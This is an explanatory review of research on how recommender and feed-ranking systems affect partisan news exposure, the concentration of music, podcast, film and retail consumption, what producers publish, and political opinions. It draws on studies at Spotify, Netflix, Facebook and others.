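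The company's figures don't rule out the second pattern. Among people whose friends had shared at least one story from each side, 4% saw no cross-cutting stories in their feeds. Some of them probably scrolled very little, since 1% saw no like-minded stories either. Friend networks also varied widely. On average, 23% of people's friends with stated politics were on the other side, but for a quarter of users the figure was below 9%.

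Other data point to similar minorities:

- About 2% of Flaxman and colleagues' readers favoured outlets well to the right of Fox News. They read a wide range of centrist and right-wing sites, but only 3% of their partisan reading came from the left.
- In 2020, 12% of Robertson and colleagues' participants accounted for 90% of all visits to unreliable news sites. These were mostly older people who identified as strong Republicans.
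- Of the YouTube histories that included any news, about 1.1% consisted mainly of far-right channels. They came from 90 people.

A Knight Foundation review reaches a similar conclusion. Nyhan, who co-wrote the review, says in *New report* that at most a minority of the public has a narrow partisan news diet. Even 1% of American adults would be more than two million people, though, and people with such diets may be unusually active in politics.

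These narrow diets exist, but the recommender's role in them is less clear. Robertson's participants visited unreliable sites more often than Google's results led them there, and YouTube suggested milder videos to far-right viewers than the ones they went on to watch. Both findings suggest that people chose this content themselves. But these people already had strong preferences when researchers studied them, so the comparisons can't show how those preferences formed. Showing that would require records of the same people from before their viewing narrowed, along with everything the platform had offered them.

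### Outside the United States

Every study of political exposure described in this section examined American users or accounts posing as Americans. The echo chamber research that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed also leaned towards the United States. A literature review for the Royal Society in Britain found echo chambers much less widespread than people commonly assume, and no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. That lack of support does not show that the hypothesis is false, especially in countries where few researchers have tested it.

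American methods are also hard to apply in other countries. Each study in this section places news on a scale between two parties or two ideologies. In a country with eight parties in parliament, a voter might see content from only two neighbouring parties, and a left–right average could miss this. Where the important divisions are religious, ethnic or linguistic, such a scale may not measure them at all.

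Kalra's experiment in India is a rare case of a platform outside the West changing what people see on a large scale. Personalisation showed some users more toxic posts and others fewer, so users of the same app differed more in how much hostility towards a minority they saw. Counting left-wing and right-wing sources would not have detected this difference.

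## Do recommendations concentrate listening, viewing and buying on fewer works?

The evidence is mixed on whether recommendations send everyone to the same hits or help people find lesser-known works, mainly because researchers have compared recommendations with different alternatives. In a large retail trial, recommendations made buying more concentrated than having none. At Spotify, personal recommendations made podcast listening less concentrated than lists of popular podcasts did.

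### New to each person, the same for everyone

A recommender can widen what each person consumes while narrowing what the whole audience consumes. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues illustrate this in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* with four users and four items, which could be novels. At first each user reads a different novel. A recommender then leads all four to read novels A and B. The table measures variety by entropy, in bits.

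| | Variety within each person's reading | Variety across all four readers |
|---|---|---|
| Each reads a different novel | 0 | 2 |
| All read A and B equally | 1 | 1 |

Everyone now reads two novels instead of one, but C and D have lost their only readers.

Fleder and Hosanagar argued in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2008) that common recommenders could concentrate buying on fewer works. They studied collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers have bought. Such a system can't recommend a product that almost nobody has bought, however well it would suit someone. Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour popular items because it has more data on them. It led the system in the earlier example to recommend a thriller to nine poetry readers.

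In Fleder and Hosanagar's simplest model, a shop sells two products to a group of similar customers and recommends whichever has sold more so far. Customers follow the recommendation with probability $r$. Otherwise they choose for themselves, and pick the first product with probability $p$. Its long-run share of sales is then

$$p(1-r) + r \quad \text{if it stays ahead,} \qquad p(1-r) \quad \text{if it stays behind.}$$

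Suppose customers would choose a thriller over a romance 55% of the time, and follow the recommendation 75% of the time. The thriller ends up with 89% of sales if it gets ahead, and with 14% if a few early customers happen to prefer the romance. Either way, sales are far more concentrated than the 55/45 split without recommendations. When recommendations have less influence, chance can sometimes make sales more equal. If customers would choose the thriller 60% of the time and follow the recommendation 25% of the time, the thriller's share settles at either 70% or 45%, and a 45/55 split is more equal than 60/40.

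Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 customers with different tastes and 50 products. The customers initially knew about most of the mainstream products and a few that suited them personally. The researchers tested a basic collaborative filter, a version that scores products lower for being popular with everyone, and a list of the five bestsellers.

| | No recommendations | Basic filter | Filter that discounts popularity | Bestseller list |
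|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Different products bought per person | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 | – |

Only the filter that discounts popularity produced the pattern in the four-reader example, in which each person's variety rose and overall variety fell. With the basic filter, people learned of more products but bought fewer different ones. The last column, which matters for the later experiments, shows that sales were more concentrated with either filter than without recommendations, but less concentrated than with a bestseller list.

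### Does a recommendation inform or persuade?

The simulated recommendations told customers that a product existed and made them temporarily more likely to buy it. When Fleder and Hosanagar removed the temporary increase, concentration hardly changed, rising by 1.4% with the basic filter and falling by 1.4% with the other. So the size of the effect on concentration depends on how much a recommendation influences people beyond making them aware of a product.

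Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021), in *The Value of Recommender Systems*, set out an experiment to separate these effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site. For each participant, they planned to take the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings and divide them at random into three groups of similar predicted quality:

- films that the site would neither recommend nor ask about
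- films that participants would be asked about but that the site would not recommend
- films that the site would both ask about and recommend

Participants would look at a film's poster, guess what rating they would give the film, and state how certain they were. If they watched more of the films they had only answered questions about than of the films left alone, awareness mattered. If they watched still more of the recommended films, the recommendation had an effect beyond awareness. Repeating the questions would show whether a recommendation moved people's guesses towards the site's predicted rating and increased their certainty. The plan also included a test of whether learning about one film changes expectations of similar ones, with similarity measured from descriptive tags, as in a 2014 study of filter bubbles on MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues.

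The experiment was planned for about 1,100 participants. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) reports that information played a meaningful role in the experiment, so recommendations did more than make people aware of films. This is a reason to take the concentrating effect in the simulation seriously. But the added influence may also be good for viewers. MovieLens displays a predicted rating for each film, and if it is accurate, someone who trusts it should end up with a film they enjoy more.

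### Recommendations compared with none

The most direct test of Fleder and Hosanagar's argument comes from a retailer's Canadian website. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) analysed an experiment that ran there from 8 to 22 August 2013, with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. About 77% of users saw no recommendations. The others saw either a panel of products that people had also viewed or a panel of products that people had also bought.

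Both panels made purchases more concentrated, and the one based on purchases had the larger effect. With that panel, the best-selling subcategory took 5.6% of sales, compared with 2.2% without recommendations, and the top five together took 14.5%, compared with 10.0%. Lee and Hosanagar adjusted for differences in group size, because a smaller group of shoppers leaves more products unsold, which raises the Gini coefficient.

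The researchers found no clear change in the variety of what each person bought. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because only 16,774 people bought anything, and most of them bought a single item. With the purchase-based panel, each of the top five subcategories shared buyers with about 52 others on average, up from 36. This suggests that people explored more widely but ended up buying from the same subcategories. Some of this increase probably came from people buying more, since purchases per buyer also rose by 5%.

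Products can lose market share even as their sales rise. Suppose a shop sells 900 copies of popular books and 100 of obscure ones, and recommendations raise these figures to 950 and 102. The obscure books' share drops from 10% to 9.7%, although they sell two more copies. Lee and Hosanagar found that less popular goods similarly gained sales but lost share. However, their analysis appears to rank subcategories rather than individual products, so an obscure product in a popular subcategory could still have lost sales.

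### Personal picks compared with popular ones

Holtz and colleagues got nearly the opposite result at Spotify. Their experiment ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019, with 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Each user saw a row of ten podcasts to try. For about half of the users, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country.

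The personal picks increased podcast plays per user by 29%. Among people who played any podcasts, each person's listening became less varied, with entropy across 13 categories 11.5% lower. But listeners became more different from one another, and plays were spread more evenly over podcasts, with the Gini coefficient for the top 1,000 falling from 0.692 to 0.642. This is the reverse of the four-reader example, as if everyone had started with novels A and B and each had then moved to a different novel.

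The two groups of listeners were not strictly comparable, because the personal picks attracted people who would otherwise have played nothing. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the drop in individual variety among people who would have listened either way, and got almost the same figure, 11.3%. But if the calculation includes all users and counts those who played nothing as having zero variety, personalisation raised average variety by 21%.

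The measured drop in variety may also partly reflect how podcasts are labeled. Spotify lets a podcast have several category labels, and the researchers divided each play equally among them. One play of a podcast with four labels therefore adds as much measured variety as four plays of podcasts from four separate categories. If the neural network picked podcasts with fewer labels, measured variety would fall even if no one's interests had narrowed. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the drop this explains.

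They attribute the conflict with Lee and Hosanagar to differences in the algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity. The measure can't be the whole explanation, because the podcast experiment also found reduced concentration using Lee and Hosanagar's measure, the Gini coefficient. A better explanation is that the retailer's control group saw no recommendations, whereas Spotify's saw a popularity list. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation had predicted opposite results for those two comparisons.

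### Listening that people direct themselves

On Spotify, recommendations are also associated with narrower listening by individuals, though no experiment established the cause. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million paying users in July 2019. Entropy ignores how alike the songs are, so the researchers represented each song as a direction in a 40-dimensional space, where songs that people often put in the same playlists point in similar directions. They then calculated how closely each person's songs matched the average direction of everything that person played. Someone who played two songs equally often would score 1 if the songs pointed in the same direction and 0.71 if they were at right angles.

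Most people chose much more varied music for themselves than the service chose for them. People whose listening became more varied over time had usually started choosing more of their music themselves. But the comparison groups editors' playlists and song-based radio with personalised playlists, and all of these are often meant to sound coherent. Someone may put on a running playlist because its songs are alike, and search for songs when they want a change. The recommendations need not have narrowed that person's taste.

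*Follow the guides*, a study of music streaming, reports that human editors and algorithms can have opposite effects on variety, and that the effect depends strongly on the type of listener. It also compares streaming with popular French radio stations. The stations repeated songs more than streaming users did, but often played more songs by less popular artists. Whether radio looks narrower than streaming therefore depends on whether one measures repetition or popularity.

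### What personalisation adds at Netflix

Netflix attributes about 80% of viewing hours to its recommendations. Without personalisation, many people would find the same shows another way or watch something else, so this figure doesn't measure how much less they would watch. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated what would happen if Netflix replaced its system with simpler ones. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data on about two million American users and 7,000 titles from February and March 2025.

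One alternative was a basic form of matrix factorisation, an older method that predicts tastes from the strongest patterns in a table of users and titles. The others were a single popularity list for everyone and a random selection. To measure concentration, the researchers used the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the titles' shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_j s_j^2$$

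If ten titles each have 10% of viewing, the index is 0.1. If one title has 55% and the other nine have 5% each, the index is 0.325, about the same as if three titles shared viewing equally.

| Change if Netflix switched to | Chance of watching anything on a given day | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| One popularity list | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
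| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

A popularity list would raise the HHI of viewing as much as a 30% cut in the number of equally watched titles, but it would barely change the Gini coefficient. The HHI depends mainly on the biggest hits because it squares each title's share. The Gini coefficient compares all pairs of titles, including the thousands that have small audiences under any system, so a researcher who used it alone would miss most of the effect.

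The model also separates the effect of good targeting from that of simply showing people a title. Viewers to whom Netflix recommends a title are more likely to watch it than average users who don't get the recommendation. About 51% of this difference is because Netflix picks people who were already more likely to watch. Another 42% is because those people respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would. Only 7% is the effect that recommending the title to anyone would have.

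These are predictions from a model by researchers who worked for Netflix, and no viewers received the alternative systems. The researchers checked the model against a real experiment that showed some kinds of title more often and others less, and its predictions of which titles gained and lost viewers had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. But replacing the whole system would be a much larger change than the modest ones in that experiment. The matrix factorisation was also untuned, so the table probably overstates how much better Netflix's current system is than a carefully built older one.

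### Who gains when the predictions improve?

Recommenders may concentrate viewing less as they get better at learning from limited data. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested this with 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every update Netflix introduced during the trial. None of the updates was meant to promote more popular or less popular titles.

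Their explanation starts from popularity bias. Suppose that, out of 100 viewers, 60 would most enjoy a hit series, 30 a moderately popular drama and ten an obscure documentary. The system identifies 15 of the drama's fans and one of the documentary's, and recommends the hit to the other 84 people. After an update, it identifies 21 of the drama's fans and two of the documentary's. Six recommendations move from the hit to the drama, and one moves from the hit to the documentary. The documentary gains little because it has few potential fans and the system has little data to identify them.

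The trial followed this pattern, with recommendations and plays shifting away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards those between the top 5% and the bottom half. The bottom half's share hardly changed. The HHI fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Subscribers with the updated system also watched for 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more different titles each, so in this case both individual and aggregate variety seem to have increased slightly.

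The trial is strong evidence about two months of updates at Netflix, but its control group also had a modern personalised recommender, so it can't show whether Netflix's recommendations concentrate viewing compared with having none. It also doesn't contradict the retail experiment, which used an off-the-shelf filter twelve years earlier. Aridor and colleagues point out that moderately popular titles gain most only once a system already matches hits reliably and has enough data on them.

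Works in minority languages may benefit less from this progress, since many have small audiences and so produce little data. This is an inference from the results for the bottom half of the catalogue, and the trial did not measure it. Totals such as the HHI are also little help in tracking these works, because a film with a few thousand viewers could lose them all without visibly changing the index.

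### Larger catalogues and longer periods

People often gain a recommender and a much larger catalogue at the same time, and the two can have different effects. Knox and Datta (2020), in *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption*, compared pairs of listeners around the time they joined Spotify. Listeners became more alike after joining, which Knox and Datta attribute to people playing a larger set of music. After adjusting for that, they found that listeners had become less alike.

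Some of the extra overlap arises simply because people listen to more artists. If two people each pick ten artists at random from 100, they will have one in common on average, and if they each pick 20, they will average four. The study measures the overall effect of joining Spotify, so it can't show how much of the remaining change came from recommendations. Fleder and Hosanagar kept the number of products fixed in their simulation and suggested that, in real markets, growing catalogues might reduce concentration by more than recommenders increase it.

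The length of a trial also matters, because popularity bias can build up as a system retrains on purchases it has influenced. The retailer updated its recommendations every three days, but its trial lasted only two weeks. Spotify did not update its podcast recommendations during the experiment, so bias could not build up this way. The effects on podcast listening shrank quickly afterwards, but Spotify had removed the row of suggestions and later gave everyone the personalised version, so the two groups no longer saw different recommendations. At Netflix, the gains in viewing held steady or grew over the 60 days. That may still be too short to show whether a little-known series that gains some viewers then generates enough data, and gets enough recommendations, to keep attracting viewers.

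## Do ranking systems change what gets published?

Netflix's trial changed which existing series subscribers found, and every comparison of feeds so far has also taken the available works or posts as given. But people who publish for money or attention notice what gets seen, and may make more of it. If they do, the available works and posts change, and so does every feed that draws on them, including chronological ones.

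Trials that randomly assign readers to ranked or chronological feeds can't detect whether ranking changes what gets published, because both groups get posts from the same pool. Suppose 20% of the posts on a platform are angry, and ranking shows them one and a half times as often as a chronological feed does, so they make up 30% of ranked feeds. Over two years, authors learn that angry posts reach more readers, and the angry share of all posts rises to 40%. Angry posts now make up 60% of ranked feeds and 40% of chronological feeds. A trial run at this point will measure the 20-point gap between the feeds but miss the rise from 20% to 40% in the chronological feed.

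Clementson (2026) calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. On this view, ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. Clementson argues that short trials can therefore find mixed effects on readers' opinions even if the risks to the wider supply of information are serious.

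### Competing to be recommended

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, model publishing as a game between producers. A list of numbers, $u_i$, describes user $i$'s tastes. Each producer makes one work, described by a similar list, $p$. The direction of $p$ is the work's genre and its length, $\|p\|$, is its quality. The platform estimates the work's value to the user as $u_i \cdot p$ and shows each user only the work with the highest estimate. A producer earns

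$$\text{profit} = (\text{number of users shown the work}) - \|p\|^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is at least 1 and sets how steeply costs rise. Doubling the quality doubles the cost if $\beta$ is 1 and quadruples it if $\beta$ is 2.

Suppose half the listeners want only jazz and half want only folk. A producer can make a jazz album worth 1 to the jazz fans, at a cost of 1, or a crossover album worth 1 to both groups. As a vector of jazz and folk values, the crossover album has a length of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}$, or about 1.41, so it costs about $1.41^\beta$.

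| $\beta$ | Cost of one crossover album | Cost of a jazz album and a folk album |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2 |

When $\beta$ is below 2, making one album that pleases everyone is cheaper than making two. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that up to $\beta=2$, there is an equilibrium (a situation where no producer can gain by switching alone) in which all producers make the same genre. They also prove that above 2, every symmetric equilibrium has more than one genre.

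The threshold rises if the two groups' tastes overlap. It is

$$\beta^* = \frac{2}{1-\cos\theta}$$

where $\cos\theta$ measures how similar the tastes are, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. A similarity of 0.5 gives a threshold of 4, and 0.9 gives 20. Producers therefore specialise when audiences differ a lot and when it is expensive to do everything well at once.

The number of producers doesn't affect the threshold, so adding musicians doesn't necessarily add genres. More competition can also lower quality. With a single user and $\beta=1$, average quality is 0.5 with two producers and 0.1 with ten, because each producer is less likely to win and so puts less into quality. Specialists can make a profit in this model because they face less competition within their genre, whereas producers who all make the same genre make no profit on average.

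The model assumes that the platform knows everyone's tastes exactly. A real platform infers them from behaviour, and producers compete for that behaviour. If jazz fans and folk fans both reply to quarrels, and the platform counts replies, the two audiences will look very similar in its data. The model's logic then implies that producers should converge on quarrels, even though the two groups enjoy quite different music.

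The ranking method also affects what creators produce. Hron and Krauth (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, simulated creators competing for exposure, using data on films and music. The variety of what they produced depended strongly on how much the system explored, meaning how often it recommended items other than its top-ranked one. Neither exercise involved real producers. Jagadeesan and colleagues do cite reports that musicians have changed the length and structure of their songs to suit Spotify, but those musicians were responding to its payment rules as well as its algorithm.

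### Learning from likes

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues examined 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half the people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court, and half about United Airlines' forcible removal of a passenger in 2017. When people got twice as many likes and shares for expressing outrage, they expressed 2–3% more of it on the next day they tweeted. For someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day, that is about a quarter of a tweet more.

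The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. People in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage but responded less to likes. They could see from their feeds that outrage was normal, so they may have had less to learn from feedback.

These are correlations, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated version of Twitter. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose an outraged or a neutral tweet to post and then received likes. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it more often. In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those instead. People evidently learn to post whatever earns likes, angry or not. But participants had an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments can't show how much people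 care about likes in ordinary life.

Neither experiment varied the ranking, and likes would influence authors on a chronological feed too. Munger, a political scientist, suggests that by far the largest effect of social media is the feedback audiences give producers.

Ranking can still strengthen that feedback. Suppose 4% of viewers like an angry post and 2% like a calm one. If 1,000 people see each post, the angry one gets 40 likes and the calm one gets 20. If ranking doubles the angry post's audience, that post gets 80 likes, which is four times the calm post's total instead of twice. In this example, abolishing ranking would weaken the incentive to write angry posts but not remove it.

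Producers may also respond to what they believe about ranking. *The Pin of Shame* (2025), an interview study, describes creators who pin inappropriate comments to the top of their posts to shame the people who wrote them. One reason was a belief that the algorithm rewards controversy. This belief was enough to change what creators did, whether or not it was true. If a platform stops rewarding arguments, creators may therefore change little until they notice.

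### Facebook's change of 2018

In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) use internal documents to describe how Facebook scored the "meaningful social interactions" that its feed favoured from January 2018. A like earned one point, an emotional reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. These points were then multiplied according to how the people involved knew each other.

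That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. A BuzzFeed list mocking things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race, while posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Political parties complained too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative in response to the new algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

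These are producers' own accounts of why they changed, which data on posts can't provide. But the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own work, and political parties have reason to blame Facebook for their own negativity. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and wanted the algorithm changed. Other figures are even harder to attribute to ranking. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and social issues rose by 43% in 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which alone could have caused the increase.

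A change in how widely posts spread can also easily be mistaken for a change in what gets published. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that shares of local Republican parties' posts had doubled relative to Democratic ones by the first half of 2019, although Democratic parties posted more often. There was no matching rise on Twitter, which is evidence against a general surge in Republican enthusiasm. But Reuning acknowledged in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* that nobody could identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

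A newer study of users' feeds, *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), reports that the 2018 change had an immediate, large and lasting effect on the proportion of political posts in those feeds. It suggests that controversial content survived because it produces the interactions Facebook was rewarding. That could happen even if people wrote no more political posts than before.

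In an earlier case, publishers' behaviour can be separated more convincingly from other causes, and the outcome was better. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook changed its ranking to favour high-quality news. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) compared German newspapers' Facebook posts with their print editions. After the changes, the political viewpoints in each newspaper's posts became about half a standard deviation less concentrated.

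If the newspapers had just had more varied news to report, their print editions should have changed too. The comparison can't rule out other reasons for editors to treat Facebook differently in those years, such as hiring more social media staff. It is still the best evidence here that ranking changes what publishers post, and in this case the newspapers offered readers a wider range of views.

### Which news outlets lose?

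News sites depend on ranking for referrals, which are visits from people who click a link on a platform. On X, ranking moves attention from news outlets to political activists, as the next section describes. Many publishers blamed Facebook's 2018 change for lost traffic. Hagey and Horwitz report that in the first half of that year, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums. These figures compare total traffic with the previous six months, so they include any seasonal decline and any loss of readers from sources other than Facebook.

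Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, tried to remove such influences by comparing referrals from Facebook with referrals from Twitter for 136 news sites from August 2017 to March 2018. They found no measurable loss from the friends-first change. They estimated a fall of 4%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 14%, a range that includes losses as large as BuzzFeed's. The data also cover only two months after the change, and even a severe loss at one large outlet would barely change an average over 136 sites.

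They did find an effect from a less famous change. In December 2017, Facebook began to demote "engagement bait", such as posts that beg readers to like or share them. Referrals from Facebook fell by 14% relative to Twitter, although the evidence for this average is fairly weak. The loss was among the newest quarter of sites, where the estimates imply a drop of more than a third. Sites that were good at search engine optimisation recovered within a month. These sites may have found better ways to attract readers, or another way to game the ranking.

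Local news did not obviously benefit when Facebook promised to promote it in early 2018. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that 11 of 13 regional newspapers got fewer interactions per post in the nine weeks after the change than in the previous two years (Owen, 2018). The count had no comparison group, so it can't show that the change hurt them, since interactions might already have been falling.

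Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, followed 40 national American news organisations for nine years. Facebook announced in February 2021 that it would test showing less political content, and applied the policy worldwide in July 2022. The table gives the estimated average number of reactions (such as likes) per news post.

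| Period | Reactions per post |
|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,793 |
| April to October 2022 | 1,185 |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 |

The 78% drop that Talaga and colleagues report, from an average of 2,397 reactions per post to 520, starts from a peak during the pandemic and a presidential election. Compared with the two years before that peak, when posts averaged 1,551 reactions, the drop is still about two-thirds.

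Reactions to 21 non-news pages, including those of Walmart and the NFL, rose over the same period, so people had not simply stopped using Facebook. Visits to a subset of the outlets' own websites stayed roughly stable, which counts against a general loss of interest in news. The two sharpest drops also came close to announced changes. Together, this evidence makes ranking the most likely main cause, but reactions are only a proxy for views. The recovery is also harder to date. It most likely began on 9 December 2024, a month before Meta announced the end of the policy and a month after a presidential election.

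Low-quality outlets lost the most reactions. They had drawn the most around elections, but under the policy all outlets fell to similar levels. Reactions then recovered only for low- and medium-quality outlets, not for the most reliable ones. The data end in February 2025, too early to show whether this lasted.

### How far does the selection argument go?

Talaga and colleagues' data fit poorly with a simple version of Clementson's argument. Reactions fell by more than three-quarters, yet the outlets went on posting about as often as before. One reason may be that posting an article takes little extra work once a newspaper has written it. Ranking should influence output more where each post takes separate work, or where a producer depends on one platform. Topix's former chief executive said that Facebook had been the site's main source of traffic, and a new owner bought the company the year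 after its losses.

Counting posts would also miss a change of tone. The Polish party could have moved from 50% to 80% negative without posting more often, and the German papers varied the viewpoints in their posts. The claim that ranking can change what producers say therefore has reasonable support. Clementson's title makes a stronger claim, that feed algorithms shape the supply of misinformation. None of the studies here measures how much new misinformation people wrote because of ranking. In Facebook's own tests, giving less weight to expected reshares reduced the proliferation of false content, but this could mean that fewer people saw it, not that people produced less.

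Clementson is right that a trial with no effect on readers doesn't rule out an effect on what gets published. But such a trial isn't evidence of that effect either, so separate evidence is needed. Researchers could get it if a platform changed its ranking in some countries before others and let them compare what the same kinds of producers published in each. Facebook came close to creating such a comparison around 2020, when it was already reducing the weight of expected reshares more broadly in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. But those countries were a poor choice for a comparison, because companies tend to intervene early where they fear violence.

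### Finding an audience for niche work

Personalised recommendations can also make it worthwhile to publish things that would otherwise have no audience. If the platform in the album example showed everyone the same album, producers would have no reason to aim at anyone but the average listener. Personalisation lets a folk album reach folk fans without having to please jazz fans. Jagadeesan and colleagues give the example of low-budget films made for specific audiences.

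The experiments in the previous section partly support this. Spotify's personalized recommendations spread listening over more podcasts than popularity lists did, and Netflix's updates helped moderately popular titles but did little for obscure ones. But neither experiment tracked whether production of niche podcasts or series increased as a result.

Platforms have their own reasons to give small producers attention. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform funded by advertising. The platform does best by recommending some posts that viewers would be better off not seeing, because exposure encourages creators to produce more, and more content attracts more attention. But exposure drops abruptly below a certain level of ability. Creators just above that level reach people interested in their category, and only abler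 ones reach a wider audience. A fairly good folk musician might reach folk fans, while a slightly weaker one gets little exposure.

Newcomers also have to decide how much effort to put in before they know whether anyone will watch. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) models how this decision depends on the link between quality and later exposure. If a platform gave every newcomer 1,000 views regardless of the response, a better first video would earn no extra views. If it gave 100 views and continued only after a good response, a better video could earn more, but a video on restoring church organs could fail because its first 100 viewers wanted football. X's boost for one post from a small account carries the same risk, since a prominent place in the feed won't help the author if the user isn't interested in the subject.

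## Do ranked feeds change political opinions?

Experiments show that changing a feed's ranking can shift people's political views slightly, but several such changes have had no detectable effect. In large trials on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, people saw quite different posts for three months and held much the same opinions afterwards. In later trials on X, changing the ranking shifted opinions about current events in one case and feelings towards the other party in another. All of these field trials involved Americans, and none could detect effects that arise when ranking changes what authors publish.

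### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of experiments. In one of them, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved randomly chosen users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). The sample was 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

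As mentioned earlier, this switch cut the time people spent on the apps and let in more posts from untrustworthy sources. It also showed them more political content. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that uncivil content on Facebook fell by almost half. The share of posts there from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from cross-cutting sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, so the share from sources without a clear leaning rose.

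Guess and colleagues had predicted that the chronological feed would make people less polarized and less informed about the campaign, but they detected no clear change in affective polarization, issue polarization (how far apart the two sides are on policy) or political knowledge. However, people in the chronological group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also rank their feeds, so the trial removed ranking from only part of what they saw.

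*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the worry about echo chambers more directly, with 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. For a randomly chosen half, Facebook demoted all posts, political or not, from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's politics. On a typical day, these users saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources, compared with 143 of 267 in the control group. The share of posts from sources with opposing politics rose from 20.7% to 27.9%.

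Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in any of their eight main measures of opinion, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (SD) on all eight. They estimated that their sample could detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD, so even a small change would probably have shown up. They also made 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with more extreme views, and none was significant.

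One likely reason is that political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. If the same was true of the 51 like-minded posts a day that the treated users lost, only three or four of those were political. The treated users also reacted to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw. The researchers only reduced like-minded content, because they thought increasing it would be harder to justify ethically. Increasing it might polarize people even if reducing it doesn't make them less polarized.

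Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they did not know why opinions had stayed the same. In Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, they suggested that a few months may be too short to change opinions, that people had already used these platforms for many years, or that people also get information from many other places.

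### Emergency changes to the ranked feed

Meta altered its ranked feed during the chronological trial. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, although they affected the control group's feed.

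Guess and colleagues found that the ranked feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a different set of Meta data and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after 3 November and stayed lower until early March. Part of the ranked feed's advantage may therefore have been temporary.

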